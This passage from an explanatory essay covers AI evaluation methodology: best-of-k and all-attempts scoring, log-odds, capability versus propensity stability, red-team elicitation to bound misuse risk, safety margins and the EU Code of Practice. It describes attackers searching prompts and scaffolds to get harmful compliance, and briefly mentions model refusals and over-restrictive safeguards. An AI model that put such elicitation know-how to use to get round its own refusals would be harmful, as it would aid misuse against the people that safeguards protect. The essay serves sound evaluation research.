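Taking the best of k attempts does not make scores more stable when successes are rare. In the last row, the success rate and the best-of-10 score both double, but the best-of-10 score rises by about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.1 for the success rate.

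Differentiating the formula shows that a small change in p changes the best-of-k score by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. This multiplier is greater than 1 when p is below about 23% for ten attempts, or below about 8% for fifty. A best-of-ten score therefore magnifies small differences on hard tasks and shrinks them on easier ones.

A benchmark contains tasks of varying difficulty, so testers can't just put its average success rate into the formula. Suppose a model averages 50%. If it has a 50% chance on every task, its best-of-10 score is 99.9%, but if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, the score is 50% however often it tries. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct version, which applies the formula to each task before averaging:

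$$\text{average best-of-}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k independent attempts is k/(k + 1). This is 91% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, because the hardest tasks keep the average below 100%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in both a capability and a propensity. They analysed earlier data on small models attempting 128 maths problems and on mostly commercial models repeatedly given 159 harmful requests. On any single problem or request, the gap between the best-of-k score and 100% shrank exponentially as k grew. The average score across all problems or requests approached 100% much more slowly, usually as a power of k, because a few had extremely low success rates.

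Llama 3 8B was an exception because it eventually complied with every request within the allowed attempts, so no very resistant requests were left to slow the change in the average. The formula is the same whether a "success" is a correct proof or a harmful reply.

### When every attempt has to succeed

For some uses, such as processing a bank's payments, every attempt has to be right, so one success in ten is worthless. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is p^k. Two models with single-attempt rates of 99% and 95% differ by 4 points, but their chances of getting ten out of ten are 90.4% and 59.9%, a difference of more than 30 points. At lower single-attempt rates, the difference in points can shrink as k increases, but the ratio always grows. A model with a 50% success rate is twice as likely as one with a 25% rate to succeed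 on a single attempt, and about a thousand times as likely to succeed ten times in a row.

This rule is the best-of-k rule applied to failures. If p is the chance that a model behaves well on one attempt, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in k attempts is 1 − p^k, so testing whether it ever misbehaves is the same as testing whether it behaves well every time.

Evaluators usually judge capability by a model's best attempt and safety by its worst, which can make identical changes look very different. Suppose a model solves a task in 95% of attempts and also behaves well in 95% of attempts, and a new prompt lowers both rates to 90%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one solution stays at practically 100%, but the chance that the model behaves well in all 50 falls from 7.7% to 0.5%.

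Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers tested 18 models without tools and ran each question six times.

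They then calculated the probability that four attempts at every question in a family, 16 in all, would all be correct. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the probability that four attempts chosen at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A single wrong answer out of six reduces this to one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. The table shows the five best models and Claude Opus 5.5, in per cent:

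| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 100.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 0.7, 6.6 or 29.4 points, depending on the scoring rule.

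The measured effect of a change in context also depends on the scoring rule. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used more reasoning, its score for getting all 16 right rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Its score for at least one success was close to 100% at both settings, so a tester who looked only at the maximum would have concluded that the extra reasoning had no effect.

The attempts in this test were far from independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, it would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 70% of the time, not the actual 92.4%. Its failures must be concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. This also explains why giving it four attempts at a question instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

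Small changes to a question often affected whether a model got it right. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right all six times. If the model lacked the skill, we would expect it to fail on the others as well. But Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one of seven earlier models got wrong, so the test probably overstates how fragile models are on ordinary questions. Some variants may also have been harder than the originals. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

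Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score for getting all 16 attempts right by 4.4 points. A score that requires every attempt to succeed is therefore sensitive to even a weak propensity to refuse.

The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bank-World* (2026), models attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one setting, Grok completed 20 tasks at least once and Opus completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks every time, while Grok completed only one every time. Gemini completed 19 at least once but none every time.

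### Log-odds as a fairer scale

Like the odds ratios that Järviniemi and colleagues used, the log-odds of a rate p keep changes near 0% and 100% from looking negligible:

$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, the fall in success from 50% to 25% is a change of −1.10, the rise in the behaviour from 5% to 20% is +1.56, and the rise in the rare success from 0.1% to 0.2% is +0.69. The capability therefore changed more than the behaviour in percentage points (25 against 15) but less in log-odds. The log-odds scale has no floor or ceiling, and reporting how often a model behaves badly instead of how often it behaves well reverses the sign of a change without affecting its size.

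The log-odds scale works best with single-attempt rates. It exaggerates changes in a best-of-k score, whereas percentage points understate them. In the best-of-ten example, the fall from 99.9% to 94.4% is a change of −4.11 in log-odds, almost four times the change in the underlying rate. A maximum therefore looks steady partly because it is expressed in percentage points.

Log-odds have drawbacks too. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers need many attempts or a statistical correction when a model always or never does something. They also don't measure harm. If each incident does the same damage, a rise from 5% to 20% adds 150 times as much damage as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

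*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses a statistical model based on this scale to estimate how much of the difference between coding agents on SWE-bench Verified comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. Among runs where each model appeared in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. In a wider set of 109 runs, where models and scaffolds overlapped less, the shares were 68%, 24% and 7%. These shares depend on which models are compared. Adding some very weak ones, for example, would increase the share due to the model.

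### Difficulty and incentives

Average and maximum scores both reduce a set of contexts to one number. Voudouris and colleagues would measure a curve instead. They describe each context by the features that might affect the behaviour and estimate

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here v is the behaviour, π the features of the context and θ the properties of the system. Capabilities and propensities have the same form, but a capability varies with the demands of the task, while a propensity varies with the incentives in the situation.

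To measure skill at arithmetic, a tester would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how often a digit has to be carried. The result might be the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. To measure honesty under pressure, the tester would vary how well the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. (The behaviour counted in this example is giving disallowed advice, which is not quite the same as dishonesty.)

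Voudouris and colleagues object to both usual ways of scoring. A benchmark average of 62.5% doesn't show which features of a problem make the model fail. A single harmful reply that red-teamers obtain after a long search doesn't show how close the model is to behaving that way in other situations.

On Voudouris and colleagues' account, capabilities and propensities are equally stable, because the whole curve belongs to the system and a new context only moves it to another point on that curve. AISI's proposal to treat the whole curve over token budgets as the capability has the same consequence. This again makes stability true by definition, though it at least treats both properties alike. Researchers can still measure how steep the curves are and find out which features matter. Some features do not obviously affect either the difficulty of the task or the system's incentives, such as the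 colons that Sclar and colleagues removed from a prompt. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there may be other kinds of feature, such as the tools available or the ambiguity of a prompt.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give these curves a specific shape. For capabilities, they use a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

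Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how steeply success rises with ability. The log-odds of success are a(θ − b). Raising a model's ability by one unit therefore raises the log-odds equally on an easy task and a hard one with the same a, although the gains in percentage points may differ greatly.

For propensities, the model succeeds only if θ, now its level of the propensity, lies within a band from b_l to b_u:

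$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

With r as half the width of the band, the researchers set

$$a'=a+e^{1/r}-1, \qquad A=\frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

These adjustments make success certain in the middle of the band and roughly 50% likely at its edges. If the band has no upper limit, the formula becomes the capability formula.

In the earlier choice between $10 for certain and two gambles, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a model at level −1 always picks the 50% chance of $30, which has the highest average payoff. A model at level 1 picks it 54% of the time, and a model at level 3 picks it 4% of the time.

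A maximum suits capabilities better than propensities because only the one-sided capability curve keeps rising. The propensity curve is a band, so a "maximum propensity" has to mean the highest rate of one chosen behaviour, such as taking the safe $10.

Prompts can change such rates a lot. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues asked 12 models to adopt levels from −3 to +3 on four propensities. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, but only 0.12 for Nemotron on introversion. These prompts explicitly asked for a bias, though, and a prompt that asked for wrong answers would presumably lower a maths score just as easily. The result is therefore weak evidence that propensities are less stable than capabilities.

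Harmless rewordings are a fairer test. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between a fixed number of tokens (here, units in a game) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the fixed amount to find the point at which a model switched from one option to the other. A model that maximizes its average payoff would switch at 10, and a risk-averse one at a lower amount.

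The researchers repeated this with 37 rewritten prompts and 31 that added an irrelevant sentence. The switching point moved by less than 0.01 tokens across the rewordings for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and by about 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but its table reports spreads, so a higher figure means less stability. These figures all exclude the fifth of wordings with the most unusual results, which makes every model look steadier.

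So a propensity can be extremely stable across wordings even when it isn't measured by a maximum score. Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steady because they calculate the average payoff and choose accordingly. If so, this propensity is stable largely because the models treat the choice as a maths problem, and propensities that a model can't calculate may be less stable.

### When a determined user chooses the context

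People who test for dangerous capabilities can reply that a maximum is the right measure, because the user chooses the context. Someone planning a cyberattack can try many prompts, build a scaffold, and run the model again after each failure. The average over prompts the attacker would never use is irrelevant. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability this way, as a number that "upper bounds the score" models will achieve on a measure of risk in a particular setting.

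The reply is right about such users, but it also applies to propensities. An attacker who looks for the prompt that makes a model most skilful will also look for one that stops it refusing. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a forum post from early 2024, suggests worst-case testing for safety-critical propensities and remarks that surprisingly few people do it.

Some researchers have since scored propensities in this way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how the highest probability of an unwanted behaviour, over all the queries a model receives, grows with the number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n queries will carry a risk above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at or below the threshold, and the queries are independent, that chance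 is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

This is the best-of-k formula with queries in place of attempts. If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, a model that receives 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of receiving at least one of them. In the 2025 paper's test of the method, estimates from 30% of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk in the rest. The forecasts assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, which a determined attacker would not do.

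Even for attackers, the maximum should be taken only over the number of attempts they could realistically make and the contexts they could create. A person using a web app, for example, can rewrite the prompt but can't replace the scaffold. If a failure sets off an alarm, an attacker may get only one attempt, and the single-attempt success rate is then the right measure.

Like most users, someone who asks for a medical opinion will probably type one question and read one answer. An average score over typical prompts predicts the skill and honesty of that answer better than a maximum score does.

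### An experiment with both properties and both rules

Researchers could separate the effect of scoring from a real difference in stability by changing the context in the same ways for capabilities and propensities, and scoring each by both its average and its maximum. They would choose tasks and behaviours with similar single-attempt rates, say between 20% and 80%, so that neither group starts close to 0% or 100%. They would prepare 40 contexts that combine neutral layouts, wordings, scaffolds and token budgets, none of which would ask for the behaviour under test.

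Each model would answer 100 capability questions and 100 propensity questions ten times in each context, for a total of 80,000 attempts. Five models would need 400,000, fewer than the 628,653 that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. The repeats would show how much results vary when the question and context stay the same. The researchers would divide the contexts at random into groups of ten, calculate the average and maximum scores for each group, and compare how much each differs between groups. To keep luck from inflating the maximum, they would choose the best context using half of the questions and score it on the other half.

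If scoring explains the whole difference, capability and propensity scores should vary about equally from group to group when both are averages, and also when both are maxima. If capabilities are more stable, their scores should vary less under both rules. The researchers should also repeat the comparison in log-odds, using single-attempt rates.

Both halves of the comparison would need the same kind of scoring. Gringras found that detecting refusals with keywords instead of a language model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

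*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* could supply some of the questions, since it covers 28 propensities with 8,376 items. When a language model rated the items without seeing the intended answers, its range matched the intended one exactly for only 30.5% of them and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Researchers would therefore need to check the items before using them.

Several studies have carried out parts of this experiment. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, came close by applying the same changes and the same scoring to factual judgements and to matters of taste:

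| Study | Properties tested | Scoring | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Both | Average only | Format and scaffold |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Preferences and factual judgements | Change in rank only | Type of writing task |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Both | Single-attempt rate and best-of-k | Number of attempts only |
| *State of What Art?* | Capability only | Average and maximum | Wording |

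In Gringras's averages, neither capabilities nor propensities are consistently more stable, since the same change of format moved MMLU scores more than bias scores but less than sycophancy scores.

The results from Trhlik and colleagues do suggest a difference. Five models compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes", and on two more factual matters, life expectancy and democracy. The models made these comparisons either for no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On matters of taste, 89.3% of the countries' positions changed significantly between at least two of these contexts, compared with 51.3% on the more factual matters.

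On a stricter test, which compared whole rankings, there were significant changes in 40% of comparisons on matters of taste and 31% on factual ones. Preferences therefore shifted more often, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the test. The factual questions are only a rough stand-in for a capability, because the researchers measured whether a model's ranking changed, not whether it was correct.

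## Using a low capability score as evidence of safety

Developers sometimes release a model partly because their tests found no dangerous ability in it. OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High for hacking, for example, although it described some of the scores as lower bounds. Inferring safety from a low score also assumes that nobody will soon elicit much more from the same model than the testers did. Because scores depend on prompts, scaffolds and token budgets, a developer has to justify that assumption or leave room for error.

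### A red team as a stand-in for outsiders

Suppose a developer worries that a model could help criminals break into hospital computers. The developer can't test this on real hospitals, so it builds a simulated network. A red team, which plays the attackers, then uses prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning to get the best result it can from the model. The developer uses that result to estimate how much real attackers could achieve.

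The argument for trusting this estimate is that attackers should not get more out of the model than the team did if the team has at least as much skill, labour and computing power as they do. That condition is plausible for some threats. A hundred full-time specialists would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a chatbot, and most of the specialists would be more skilled.

No red team can find every better prompt or scaffold that others might publish next year. The safety argument therefore covers only a limited period, while the team and attackers have access to the same public methods. When methods improve, the developer repeats the test and restricts access to the model if it now scores at a dangerous level.

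Earlier sections show how a low capability score can be misleading evidence of safety. The testers may be less skilled than outsiders. For example, Google's security specialists got GPT-4 Turbo to perform far better on buffer overflows than Meta's researchers had. The substitute task may also leave out the ability that matters. For example, a code-breaking test would miss most of a model's improvement if the model had improved mainly at attacking web applications.

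Outsiders can also put in more work than any evaluation team. A hundred people working 40 hours a week for six weeks spend 24,000 hours on a model, while a million users who each experiment for ten minutes spend about 167,000. Most of the users' work is unskilled and few of them want to do harm, but a user who finds a good method can post it for everyone else.

Finally, the developer can restrict access only while it controls the weights. If it publishes them or someone steals them, outsiders can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't withdraw it, whatever a later test finds. A red team that used only prompts would miss abilities that only retraining can restore, such as the knowledge suppressed in Yi-6B.

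### How large should a safety margin be?

A safety margin is a gap that the developer leaves between the highest score it accepts and the score it considers dangerous. If s is the measured score, m the margin and D the dangerous level, the developer treats the model as safe only when

$$s + m < D$$

If the dangerous level is 60% and the margin is 15 points, the developer has to act once a model scores 45%. A model that scores 44% passes. If outsiders later raise its score by 10 points, it is still below the dangerous level, but if they raise it by 25, it reaches 69% and the margin was too small. The margin has to cover both what the testers missed and whatever people discover before the next test.

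In March 2024, METR published experiments meant to help set such margins. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server or answering research questions. In a basic scaffold, the original model solved 5% of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 version, which had that training, solved 30% in the same scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

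METR then tried to raise the 30% score with better prompts and more tools. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to only 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the real gain could have been from nothing to about 16 points.

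METR tentatively concluded that testers should not rely on a model that hasn't had basic training in following instructions and using tools, but that large further gains may be hard to get. Its estimate of the gain from basic training may be too high, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out many obvious techniques, so its estimate of further gains may be too low. Two ready-made scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, which suggests that outsiders can easily make a model perform worse as well as better.

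### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of 8 points on one test can't be compared directly with a gain of 8 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique. If a model without the technique would need C′ to reach the same score, then

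$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. The table shows some of the other estimates, with the cost of fine-tuning as a share of the original training and the cost of running the model as a multiple of the usual cost:

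| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
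| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. They were also cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, or $500,000, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Many people who could never afford to train such a model could therefore afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one known to be dangerous.

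A developer could use these figures to set a margin by estimating how well a model trained with, say, ten times the computation would score. But the figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and many of their estimates are lower bounds taken from other people's papers. A calculator also helps mainly with arithmetic, whereas ten times more training would improve a model at most things. It is also unclear how much several techniques add when combined.

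### Why the older estimates may no longer apply

In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* still cited gains equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute. But some of the techniques now add much less. For example, newer models reason without being asked, so a test at release already includes most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

Larger token budgets, by contrast, have become more useful. METR's agents in 2024 had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. AISI says that until recently models tended to level off early because they lost track of their work and recovered badly from mistakes. On hacking tasks, however, it says that models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent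 model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, according to AISI. METR's gain of 8 points is therefore a poor guide to the margin that a model needs today.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how much several weak test conditions might lower a score when combined. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, such as a lower reasoning setting, a simpler scaffold and no tools, which reduce the score to 9.9%.

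This probably overstates the effect of elicitation. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The scaffold step nearly halves the score, but it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5 Sonnet. When Liu and Han kept the model fixed, Claude Opus 5.5 lost only about 2 points in a minimal scaffold.

### AISI's checklist and the search for a sufficient budget

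AISI uses a checklist to help its testers avoid under-elicitation. They choose a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. They also look for gross failures they can fix, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They record failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

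The protocol also distinguishes between attackers by how well they can build scaffolds, whether they know enough about a subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they can afford. A tester can then ask which attackers could reach a given score. The answer is more useful for judging risk than the score alone.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for tokens. The idea is to raise the budget until the model stops solving additional tasks. A low score at that point is better evidence of a limit in the model. AISI is also developing ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs.

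A model may stop solving new tasks because of how it is tested. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, at least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and few ran out of tokens. A scaffold that handed the work to a fresh agent might have made more progress, as one did in Fulcrum Research's poetry task.

### What the EU asks of developers

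The European Union has turned some of these ideas into commitments for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to:

- test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, suited both to the people who might misuse the model and to its expected use;
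- include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and what margin they used, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- keep monitoring the model after release, in most cases with free access for independent testers, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

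The last commitment is important because it doesn't depend on the developer anticipating everything before release. The weakest commitment is probably the margin, which has to be "appropriate" but has no minimum size. A developer could comply with a margin of 5 points or 25 if it can justify the choice.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) suggests that public reporting on elicitation was uneven. It lists what eight developers reported for one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as extra attempts, tools and scaffolds, though OpenAI did not specify which tests used some of these methods. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

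The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only one of those five, xAI, as a signatory, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer may have done elicitation without describing it publicly. The lack of a public description also doesn't prove that xAI broke the Code, because the reports the Code requires go to the AI Office.

### Low scores in academic papers

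Academic papers are another source of low scores, and most of them leave out the information needed to interpret those scores. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract the test settings from the 4,766 papers whose full text was available. The table shows how often papers disclosed each setting that applied to the model they tested:

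| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable configuration setting | 1.18% |

The last figure represents 36 of the 3,052 papers that could be assessed. The share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. A paper fails if it omits even one setting, so those that failed may have reported others. But without the reasoning and tool settings, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked an ability or the test didn't elicit it.

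Readers may also apply the results to the wrong models. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, although the median paper's best model was well behind the strongest one available at the time of the test. The size of that lag is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Among papers that gave the date, the lag was about a third as large. The audit doesn't cover developers' own safety tests, but a policymaker who cites a paper as evidence that AI can't do something dangerous may be relying on results from an old model in an unknown configuration.

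### The cost of eliciting too much

Elicitation has no natural end, since a tester can always try another prompt or a larger budget. Repeated runs add to the cost, and AISI's software for stopping them early saves the least money when successes are rare. When a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, the software requires more data before stopping, because even one success may be what the test is meant to find.

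Heavy elicitation can also test a model under conditions that hardly any user will meet. In some runs, McFadyen and colleagues told models immediately whether each answer was correct, but someone who follows a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. A score that depends on instant feedback would exaggerate the risk from that person, so the developer might withhold a useful model or add safeguards that block legitimate work.

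This is a good reason to match the test to particular users, as AISI's protocol does, but it doesn't make a low-budget test sufficient. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, because high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do and low budgets indicate what most people could do. The Code likewise allows the depth of an assessment to depend on the size of the risk (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

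What counts as realistic also changes with prices. If the price of tokens fell by 90%, an $85 attempt at AISI's simulated network attack would cost $8.50, and far more people could afford to repeat it. A developer that controls its model can test it again when prices fall, but one that publishes the weights has to allow for future prices in its original margin.
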